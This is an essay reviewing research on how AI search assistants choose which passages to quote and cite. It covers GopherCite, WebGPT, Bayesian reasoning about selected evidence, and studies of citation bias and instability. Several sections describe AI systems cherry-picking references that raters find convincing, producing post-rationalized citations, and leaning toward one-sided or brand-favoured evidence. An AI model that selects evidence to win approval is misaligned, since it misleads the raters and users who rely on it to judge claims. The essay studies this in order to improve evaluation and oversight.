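# Making an AI's Evidence-Selection Rule Legible to Human Evaluators

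## What a rater must know to learn from evidence an AI has chosen

Many AI systems answer factual questions with passages quoted from web pages or documents, so that a reader can check the answer without repeating the search. Such a system usually finds much more text than it quotes. The *candidate pool* is everything its searches return for a question, and the *shown passages* are the ones it quotes or cites. For someone who sees only the shown passages, the right conclusion depends on how the AI selected them.

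A *rater* judges an AI's answers, in training or in evaluation, with the help of evidence the AI supplies. Raters matter more than any other readers for how these systems develop. Developers typically ask raters which of two answers is better, train a second model (a reward model) to predict their verdicts, and steer the AI towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A systematic mistake by raters can therefore carry over into the AI's behavior.

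People who judge claims this way seem to rely on the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported using it most often (67.8% overall), ahead of the AI's explanation (51.8%) and its verdict (41.1%). But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 human comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions and found a preference for more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The effects are small, with one standard deviation more citations lowering an answer's chance of being preferred by 3.5 percentage points. Still, that preference gives an AI no reason to show more of the evidence it found.

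### What a verified quote establishes

DeepMind's GopherCite is a simple example of the problem. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a 280-billion-parameter language model to give a verbatim quote with each answer. The software sent the question to Google Search, took up to ten results, and had the model write many candidate answers, each based on one of those pages. As the model wrote each quote, the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in the source. A reward model then scored the candidates (16 or 64 of them in the best versions), and the user saw the one with the highest score.

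Raters saw the answer, the quote and the page title. Their instructions described the model as untrustworthy and the quote as always legitimate, and told them not to use outside tools such as Google Search. They judged whether the answer was *plausible* (a reasonable reply) and whether it was *supported* (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The task was designed this way because checking a short quote is much quicker than researching a question from scratch. On filtered sets of test questions, the best versions of the model gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation.

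Verified quotes have since become an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Citations* describes how they work for its Claude models. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model identifies those that support each claim, and software copies out their exact text. Anthropic has described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to reproduce wording from Wikipedia from memory, so that a fast lookup can confirm that the words appear there.

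All of this proves only that the text exists and says what the AI quotes it as saying, not that the text is right. When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan.

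A verified quote also doesn't show raters what else the search found, and this is harder to notice. One test question was whether microwave ovens destroy a gigantic amount of nutrients. GopherCite answered no, added that microwaving might even help food retain nutrients, and quoted a page to that effect. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. They would have seen the same screen whether the other search results all agreed or this was the only page that made the claim.

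Menick and colleagues list "misleading or cherry-picked quotations" among the limitations of their system, GopherCite. Their example is a study that seems convincing to someone who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had put the problem more strongly a few months earlier in *WebGPT*. Their OpenAI system, also called WebGPT, browsed the web and collected quotes as references. Raters judged whether those references supported the answer and did not have to do their own research. Nakano and colleagues wrote that this procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". Both teams suggested debate, in which models also look for evidence against a claim, as a possible remedy.

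The incentive comes from how GopherCite's answers were scored. Its reward model received only the chosen quote from the retrieved text, because its designers wanted it to have the same information a human would have. The score therefore could not penalize an omission unless a rater happened to know what had been left out.

Evidence that WebGPT actually cherry-picked is much weaker. The "early signs" that Nakano and colleagues report are that the model tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. They tested this with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, in skeptical, neutral and affirming wordings. Affirming questions seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and the wording had no clear effect on whether the answers endorsed the false belief. They also assessed only the answers, not the references the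 model had passed over. The argument from incentives seems stronger to me than this evidence.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, describes raters, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who fact-checked AI-written sentences with help from an assistant that searches the web and picks verbatim quotes. The interface guaranteed that quoted text came from the web page, but warned that it might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. A rater can look for those faults in the passage itself, but the passage doesn't show how many others supported the opposite conclusion, although these raters could also see the assistant's search queries and result snippets.

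A disclosure about how an AI chose its evidence should be judged by whether it makes the rater's belief more accurate, not by whether it increases trust. The same experiments show why. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, raters were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% with the search results and chosen quotes. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they followed the assistant more. They did better when the verdict was right and worse than unaided when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Even the gain from quotes disappeared in a later round, once raters had more practice.

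### Bayes' rule for selected evidence

An AI's *selection rule* specifies the probability that it will show each possible set of passages, given the question, the pool and the context. An AI has a selection rule even if nobody wrote one down and its choices come only from training.

To see where the rule enters a rater's reasoning, take Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

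odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

With chosen evidence, the observation is that the AI *showed* these passages, S. That the passages exist is only part of it. So the ratio is:

P(AI shows S | claim true) / P(AI shows S | claim false)

Each of these probabilities combines two ingredients. For every candidate pool C that the search might have returned, multiply the chance of getting that pool by the chance that the AI would then show S, and add up the results:

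P(AI shows S | claim true) = Σ P(C | claim true) × P(AI shows S | C, question, context)

The last factor is the selection rule. A rater may know roughly how often true and false claims attract supporting passages, but still be unable to compute the ratio without some idea of the rule. The formula assumes that the AI learns about the claim only through the pool; an AI with private knowledge of the answer could select differently depending on whether the claim is true.

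Economists study a closely related problem called Bayesian persuasion, but their standard model assumes the receiver has the knowledge that a rater lacks. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a sender chooses how messages will depend on the truth, and the receiver observes both that choice and the message. Their example is a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts at 50%. The prosecutor designs an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Knowing this, the judge moves to exactly 50% on a report of guilt, and so convicts 60% of defendants. The prosecutor gains, but the judge's beliefs are accurate because half of those convicted are guilty. A judge who mistook the investigation for a flawless test would be certain of guilt after every report of guilt and wrong half the time. Variants relax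 other parts of the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender conceal results while the receiver still knows the design. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender may disclose any subset of results, but each one carries the label of its experiment and the receiver knows that others may be missing. To apply these results to a rater, one must first teach the rater the AI's selection rule, or something close to it.

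### One passage out of ten

Suppose a rater initially thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. Each passage a search returns supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the other passages. The AI shows the rater one passage, which supports the claim.

If the AI drew that passage at random, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so a rater who starts at even odds should move to two to one, or about 67%.

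Now suppose the AI looks through ten passages and shows a supporting one whenever there is one. If the claim is true, the probability that at least one of the ten supports it is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.9999. If the claim is false, the probability is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.972. The ratio is about 1.03, so the rater should move only from 50% to about 51%. The passage gives the rater almost no information, because the AI would nearly always have found one like it even if the claim were false.

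If the AI instead shows a passage that fails to support the claim whenever it can find one, a supporting passage appears only when all ten support the claim. This outcome is 1,024 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| How the AI picks the passage | Chance of showing support if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
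| Supporting one of ten, if any | 0.9999 | 0.972 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Supporting one only if all ten support | 0.0060 | 0.0000059 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The rater could be reading the same words in all three cases. A rater who treats chosen evidence as if it were a random sample, an error called *selection neglect*, would be 67% confident in the claim each time. But when the AI searches only for support, the claims it finds support for are true 51% of the time. The rater would be overconfident on almost every question, because such an AI finds a supporting passage in nearly 99% of cases. Most of what the rater could learn from the search comes from its rare failures. If the AI returns no supporting passage, the probability that the claim is true drops to about 0.4%.

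Two of the assumptions behind these numbers are questionable. Web pages copy each other, so ten results may amount to only three or four independent chances of finding support, in which case selection weakens the chosen passage less. Passages also differ in strength. If a kind of passage appeared with probability 0.6 for a true claim but only 0.001 for a false one, the best of ten would still have a likelihood ratio of about 100, down from 600 for a random draw. Selection weakens evidence most where support is easy to find for false claims too, as it often is for contested questions.

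GopherCite scored up to 64 candidates and showed the winner, which looks more like searching for support than drawing at random, though the comparison is loose because GopherCite chose its answer along with the quote. Raters generally don't have such a simple rule to apply, and a real system's choices can also vary between runs, contexts and months. There are three main ways to help the rater interpret the evidence. *Procedural disclosure* tells the rater how the AI searched and chose, for example its queries, the number of results and the ranking criteria. A *pool sample* lets the rater read passages drawn at random from the candidate pool, whether or not the AI showed them. A *behavior summary* gives the rater statistics or a short description of how the AI has selected evidence across many past questions.

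## How current systems get from a question to the passages they show

GopherCite sent the user's question to Google. Newer systems write their own search queries, sometimes over several rounds, and often send them to search engines whose results only a language model will read. Most of these systems go through the stages below, though some never open full pages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What does the work |
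|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | Question, conversation, developer's instructions | A decision | Language model |
| Rewriting | Question, conversation, earlier results | Search queries | Language model |
| Retrieving | Queries | A few dozen pages at most | Search engine |
| Ranking | Those pages | An ordered list | Search engine |
| Opening | Titles and snippets | Full text of some pages | Language model |
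| Citing | Page text, in order | A handful of sources | Language model |
| Writing | Page text and the model's memory | The answer | Language model |

### Replaying the searches

An answer shows its citations but not the searches behind them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 90 days of daily answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. To recover the searches, they replayed the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini 13 times through the companies' APIs, programming interfaces that expose the intermediate steps. ChatGPT's API returns the queries the model wrote and a ranked list of the pages found, so Chen and Koudas could compare the pages ChatGPT could have cited with those it did cite. Gemini's API gives no ranked list, so the results on ranking come from ChatGPT alone.

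ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. All 22,315 pages it cited came from its search results.

The study is limited by its small models (GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and by its commercial questions, which were written for an internet provider and mostly concern prices and products rather than disputed facts. Consumer apps may also behave differently from the APIs. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this last point from conversations that 613 people donated from their own accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt, and its answers cited about 4. That proportion is close to the one in the replay, although about 5% of the cited pages did not appear in the logged search results. Other platforms differ more,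 with Grok citing 1.8% of the pages it retrieved and DeepSeek 34.1%.

### Deciding to search and writing the queries

Models differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. The developer's instructions account for part of such differences. OpenAI's o4-mini searched in response to 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's.

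When a model searches, it rarely uses the user's exact wording. In the replay, ChatGPT turned each question into about four short keyword queries that kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries, and to 28% it added a brand the user had not mentioned.

To find out where the brands in the searches came from, Chen and Koudas turned search off and asked the models which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. ChatGPT's model included a brand in its searches in 67% of cases if it had named that brand from memory, and in 11% of cases if it had not. So the search leans towards brands the model already recommends from memory, before any results come back. A rater who sees three citations about one company cannot tell whether the company stood out in a neutral search or the model searched for it by name. These are associations, and well-known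 brands also differ from obscure ones in size and press coverage. But in a second set of questions, about niche business software whose vendors the model could recall little about, only 3% of queries contained a brand the user had not mentioned.

The user's beliefs can also bias the queries. Nakano and colleagues had too few questions to settle whether this happened with WebGPT. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports a larger and more controlled test of ten recent models. Each model searched collections of 19 to 29 short documents, writing its own queries and choosing what to open. The documents were fictional so that no model could know the answers from training. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it.

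With GPT-5.6 Luna, this suggestion cut the share of runs in which the search found any document supporting the right answer by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the user's wrong name would return documents about that name. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the drop came from this or from a real preference for confirming evidence. The distinction matters little to the rater, because the candidate pool contains less of the opposing evidence in both cases.

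### Retrieving and ranking

The search engine returns a short list of pages for each query. Amani and colleagues counted about 14 pages per query for ChatGPT, 9 for Claude and Grok, and 5 for DeepSeek, and each platform's engine favored its own set of websites. A rater who repeats the search on Google will probably not see the same list. When the queries were replayed, 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, and 99% were missing from Bing's top 30.

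The search step has a large effect on what users see. Chen and Koudas measured how often ChatGPT's searches returned each page and how often they placed it in the top five. These two numbers explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. Properties of the pages themselves, such as length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8%. It is mostly unknown what determines the ranking. Pages closer in meaning to the query tend to rank higher, as do pages that share more words with it, but both relationships are weak (rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.08).

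Ranking pages by relevance does not balance the two sides of a question, so ten highly relevant pages can all argue for the same conclusion. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of one-sided evidence in *Factual Yet One-Sided* by adding true but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. On average, the added documents made up 18.9% of the documents on a topic, and the answers of all four language models tested shifted towards the favored side. Checking each quoted fact would not have revealed the problem, because the facts were correct.

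The order of documents also matters, especially for systems that search in rounds. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a public research agent the same documents on 36 debate questions, ranking supporting documents first in some runs and opposing documents first in others. They scored each document from −1 (opposes the claim) to +1 (supports it). The average score of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. Paired runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs had different queries. The documents an agent reads early can therefore change which ones it finds later.

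Xiao and Yu tested whether the order of search results affects a model's answer. They swapped two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models gave detectably more wrong answers, with increases of 7.6 to 66 points. When the models instead received all the evidence in full upfront, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two conditions differ in more than order, though, because the searching models had only three tool calls for queries and documents combined.

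Some of these errors occurred because the model never opened the document supporting the right answer. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs where it didn't open that document, and in none of the 58 runs where it did. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening it. A record of which pages a system opened would explain errors caused by an unopened document, but not errors made after reading it.

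### Choosing what to cite

ChatGPT mostly cites pages near the top of the list it receives. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Chen and Koudas used a statistical model to predict which pages in each list ChatGPT would cite. Rank alone scored 26.8% on a scale from 0% (no help in predicting) to 100% (perfect prediction). Adding every measured property of the pages, including how well they matched the question, raised the score only to 32.5%, which leaves much of the choice unexplained.

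Among pages of equal rank, ChatGPT was more likely to cite companies' own pages (1.71 times the odds) and websites that its model had named from memory (1.60 times). It often retrieved Reddit threads and product comparisons but seldom cited them, with about a third of the odds of other pages at the same rank. Readers might expect to find complaints and alternatives there, so for commercial questions this could tilt the visible evidence towards what companies say about themselves.

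Chen and Koudas tested whether ChatGPT cites top-ranked pages because they are better or because it reads them first. They took 100 questions with eight real sources each and showed the sources to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini in eight rotated orders, so that every source appeared once in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it 57% to 59% of the time regardless of position. Part of the advantage of a high rank in ChatGPT therefore comes from position alone, but not all of it, because the search engine's original ranking still predicted citations after the shuffling.

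A system that cites the top results is better for a rater than one that cites whatever supports the answer. If the ranking ignores which side a page takes, the first result is close to a random draw with respect to the claim. In the ten-passage example, that would keep the likelihood ratio near 2, compared with 1.03 for a system that looks for support. But this holds only if the queries were neutral, and the brand results suggest that they often aren't.

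### Writing the answer

An answer can draw on more than the pages it cites. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used language models to check whether the retrieved pages supported each one. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page and probably came from the model's memory. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

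The replay shows the same influence of memory. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, it cited no page naming that brand to support the mention.

Chen and Koudas also tested how brand names affect an answer when the evidence stays fixed. They gave the models 60 sets of five products, described in profiles of equal length, and asked for a top three with the brand names either visible or hidden. Revealing the names changed a product's chance of reaching the top three by 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for ChatGPT's model, and by 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Spectrum, a cable company, lost 33 points with ChatGPT's model once its name was visible. Even when the prompt stated that the names were random and carried no information, the same profile reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Publisher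 names had much less effect. These results concern which products the answer recommends, not which passages it cites, but a rater who checks the cited facts would find nothing wrong with any of these rankings.

One-sided answers were common a year ago and may still be. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search products, found that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of debate questions and Copilot's to 94.8%. These figures measure the final answers, and a bias at any earlier stage could have produced them.

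### Citations that come after the answer

A model may read the pages, form an answer and cite what it used, as the stages so far suggest, or it may settle on an answer first and then look for a passage to go with it. In the second case the citation is *post-rationalized*, meaning that the cited passage did not influence the answer. The passage may still support the answer, in which case a rater who checks it will find nothing wrong.

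In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model cites passages for what they say. They had Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, answer questions from five passages with citations. Then they copied a few words of the answer into another passage, where the words provided no evidence, and ran the model again. A model that cites passages for what they say should not cite the altered one. Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases when it was a random document, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the first answer had not cited. These percentages cover only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, and the experiment had no control run without the added words.

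*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) reproduced the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the control. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added just four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model repeated its answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

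The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 9.1% on a third. Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as roughly one citation in seven. The rate was 2.9% on questions about ordinary web text. The control rate was zero because, without the planted words, the model received the same input and gave the same answer.

In another version of the test, the planted words went into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers, but it did so in 100% of answers without planting, so the high rate isn't evidence that the planted words attracted the citation.

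They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. One agent, R-Search, did 3 points worse on the web text. These results are not surprising, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the passage it used. But the agents worked from five fixed passages, and they might cite more faithfully when they run their own searches.

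"One in seven" is the share of citations that four planted words could move, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized. The model may never have used the passage behind a citation that stayed in place, and a citation that moved may have been faithful before the words were planted. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in it. The test does show that surface wording can decide which passage gets the citation.

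Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered simple questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed how likely the model was to add a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. By amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing, they restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

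They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it. This is plausible but not established, because they did not trace how the model produces its answers and so could not check how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

A citation is post-rationalized when the model already had an answer from training and then found a passage to match. The formula for selected evidence doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that the AI learns about the claim only through the candidate pool. The model is closer to the system that searches ten passages for a supporting one. The passage adds little, so the rater should mostly consider how often the model answers such questions correctly from memory.

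### A chain of rules

The model's queries and the search engine together determine the candidate pool. The selection rule covers only the choice of passages from that pool, and the search engine influences that choice too, because the order of its results affects what the model opens and cites. The passages shown therefore result from a chain of rules, partly outside the language model, even though the chain looks like a single rule to a rater.

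No single component has a full record of how the passages were selected. The language model receives a list of results, but not the reasons for their order or the pages the search engine left out. The search engine works from the queries and does not help decide which results the answer will cite. The software that connects the two can log much more. Chen and Koudas relied on such logs, and *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) uses traces from the web version of ChatGPT that include the queries, the retrieved candidates and the selected references. Citations alone are a poor substitute for these logs, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as a full record of what a system retrieved.

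Even a complete log records only one run. A rater can learn from it that ChatGPT had 26 pages and cited 3, but not how likely ChatGPT was to cite a different 3, or whether any of the pages influenced the answer.

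## How the choice varies by run, by context and over time

An AI may cite different pages when someone repeats a question a minute later, even if its selection rule has not changed, because the rule is probabilistic. The probabilities can also differ between users, questions and products. They can change over time as companies update their models and search indexes, which is called *drift*. These kinds of variation look alike when a rater compares only two answers, but they affect the rater's conclusions differently.

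### Why randomness alone does little harm

In the earlier example, each passage supports a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.3. Suppose the AI flips a coin for every question. On heads it shows a random passage, and on tails it checks ten passages and shows a supporting one if there is one. The rater knows about the coin but never sees the result.

P(supporting passage | claim true) = ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9999 ≈ 0.800

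P(supporting passage | claim false) = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.972 ≈ 0.636

The likelihood ratio is about 1.26, so a rater who starts at 50% should move to about 56%.

The rater has to average the probabilities, not the likelihood ratios. Averaging the ratios of 2 and 1.03 would give 1.51 and a belief of 60%, which is too high because searching turns up a supporting passage more often than a random draw does. Of the supporting passages this AI shows, 69% come from searches, where the claim is true 51% of the time, and 31% come from random draws, where it is true 67% of the time. Overall, 56% of the claims are true, which matches the rater's belief. Seeing the coin would make the rater better informed, but the rater's beliefs are still accurate on average without it.

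This works only if the coin flip doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If the AI drew a passage at random when the claim was true and searched for a supporting one when it was false, a supporting passage would be evidence against the claim and would lower the rater's belief in it to 38%.

The calculation also fails when the AI's selection rule changes over time. Suppose the rater learned the coin's odds from a year of checked answers, and an update then makes the AI search for support every time. The rater still gives each claim a 56% chance of being true, but only 51% of the claims now are. A rater who had learned that the AI always draws at random would be further off, at 67%. More answers from before the update would not help either rater.

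Context can cause the same error without any change over time. Suppose the AI draws at random on uncontroversial questions and searches for support on contested ones. A rater who learned from an even mix of the two would settle on 56%. If that rater then judged only contested questions, the belief would be too high whenever a supporting passage appeared.

### Asking the same question again

Most studies of repeated runs report *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of items two runs share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two runs that each return ten pages and have five in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

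In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang and colleagues ran 80 real user queries, half in English and half in Chinese, on the web version of ChatGPT, 20 times each with GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times each with GPT-5.5 Instant. The candidate pools of two runs overlapped by an average of 0.30 with GPT-5.3 and 0.29 with GPT-5.5, which means that two pools of the same size share a little under half of their pages. More than 40% of the candidate pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 10% appeared in 14 or more. GPT-5.5 found an average of 132 different pages per query across its 20 runs.

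The replay by Chen and Koudas gives lower figures for ChatGPT's smaller model. Between two runs on the same day, its search queries overlapped by 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%. Differently worded queries can lead to the same page.

Other systems are steadier, though the studies don't all count the same things. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) compared cited websites instead of pages. Sielinski sent Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics once a day for nine days. For a repeated query, the median overlap was 0.50 on Perplexity, 0.33 to 0.40 on SearchGPT and 0.29 to 0.31 on Gemini. Answers with many citations were no less consistent than answers with few. Sielinski also repeated the queries about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for much of the web to change. The share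 of Gemini's citations going to the website it cited most still ranged from 5.3% to 7.7%.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, which draws its answers from Reddit discussions. They sent each question three times, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts, and the median overlap among the other pairs was 0.26. For questions from small communities, only 24.6% of pairs matched exactly. A rater's best guess about whether a second run would bring up new evidence therefore depends on the subject.

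Long research reports are the least repeatable. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) ran one cybersecurity prompt ten times through Google's Deep Research agent. Each report cited about 79 pages, but the median overlap between two reports' citations was barely above 0.01. The result comes from a single open-ended prompt, and citations would probably overlap more for a narrower question.

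### Where the runs part ways

Much of this variation arises during retrieval, before the AI chooses what to show. When two runs of Reddit Answers retrieved the same posts, 89.6% of the pairs for large communities had nearly identical text. When the posts differed, Goyal and colleagues found that level of agreement in only one pair out of 8,657. The selection rule of Reddit Answers may therefore hardly vary, even though the posts it selects from do.

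Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, found a similar but weaker pattern in a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each with the model, documents and settings held fixed. The system found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. So for almost one question in five, the right page was in the pool in some runs and missing in others.

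They then compared pairs of runs that gave different answers to find the first step at which the runs diverged. In 43.9% of the pairs, the runs first diverged in the search, and the most common difference was the number of queries the model sent in the first round. In 18.0%, the searches matched and only the final text differed. These percentages depend on the similarity thresholds they used, but in 185 pairs the runs contradicted each other on a fact after identical searches, so making the search consistent would not remove all the variation.

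ChatGPT's answers can also vary when it cites the same websites. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers to questions that call for a list, running each question 50 times per engine and country. It scored agreement between two lists from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top items. Agreement between ChatGPT runs was 0.82 when both the search query and the cited websites matched, and 0.77 when only the query matched. Runs that cited the same websites may still have read different pages on them, which this comparison could not detect.

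The rater's calculation is the same whether the randomness comes from the search or from the choice of passages, because the formula for selected evidence averages over both. To measure the selection rule itself, a researcher has to give the model the same pool of passages repeatedly, since citations in ordinary runs can differ because either the pool or the choice changed.

### How context changes the evidence

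An AI draws its search terms from the conversation history as well as the latest question. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, about 30% of the terms in the first round of queries could have come from the latest prompt and about 80% from the conversation history, with some terms appearing in both. A rater who sees only the last question and its answer therefore misses much of what shaped the search.

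*Personas*, or descriptions of the person asking, also change which evidence the AI selects, though less than chance does. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), two runs with the same persona had an average source overlap of 0.39 on GPT, 0.23 on Gemini and 0.33 on Perplexity. With different personas, the overlap was only 0.07 to 0.08 lower. But some changes consistently went in one direction. For questions about insurance, the share of runs with a price word in the search queries rose from 4% without a persona to between 37% and 40% with either of two personas. Repeating the question would average out random differences, but not a lean towards price that comes from the persona.

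The choice of engine makes a much larger difference. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity gave for ten prompts. The average overlap between two engines was 0.007, and 87% of the comparisons had no page in common. In the larger data set of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, the average agreement was 0.69 between two lists from the same engine and 0.51 between lists from different engines. Knowing Perplexity's choices therefore does little to help a rater predict Gemini's. Asking from Germany instead of the United States made little difference on average, but it noticeably affected about one question in six.

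Raters would have difficulty telling in advance which questions get stable answers. The individual question accounted for about two thirds of the differences in stability, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Objective questions got steadier lists than subjective ones, but all the question features the researchers recorded explained only about a fifth of the differences between questions. The study examined the items in an answer, not the passages behind them, so the evidence could follow a different pattern.

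*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found, across 11,500 queries, that changing the device or the query syntax altered AI search results more than traditional search results.

### Change over weeks and versions

The best measurements of drift come from the 90 days of answers about home internet that Chen and Koudas collected. Some pages of a website get more citations than others, and they asked how long those differences last. They split the 90 days into six two-week windows and calculated how much of the variation in citations between pages of the same website two windows had in common. Within a single window, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable, and the rest was chance. Across windows, much less of it carried over:

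| Engine | Shared after two weeks | Shared after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

After ten weeks, only about a fifth of the pattern that ChatGPT repeated within a window remained. Perplexity's figures are less certain because it cited nothing in 96% of its answers. All three sets of figures come from one commercial market, where prices and offers change often, so citations on settled scientific questions may last longer.

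An ordinary reliability check would not have revealed this. When Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations on odd and even days separately, the two counts correlated at 0.82, which looks very stable. But odd and even days both cover the whole period, so a page that was popular in June and forgotten by September contributes to both counts. Statistics about an AI's choices could pass the same kind of test and still be out of date.

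Studies that compare only two dates tend to exaggerate drift, because they count randomness as change. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, repeated their queries after about two months. The links in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, and those in Google's ordinary results by 45%. They collected one answer per query on each date, so some of the 82% difference in AI Overviews might have appeared between runs minutes apart. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked Asta, a literature search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, ten questions twice, four days apart. Between 34.2% and 95.5% of the references in the first report reappeared in the second, depending on the question. Scientific literature changes little in four days, so randomness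 is probably the main reason for the differences. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) describes a way to separate randomness from drift by sending the same prompt up to ten times in succession and comparing only runs less than a day apart.

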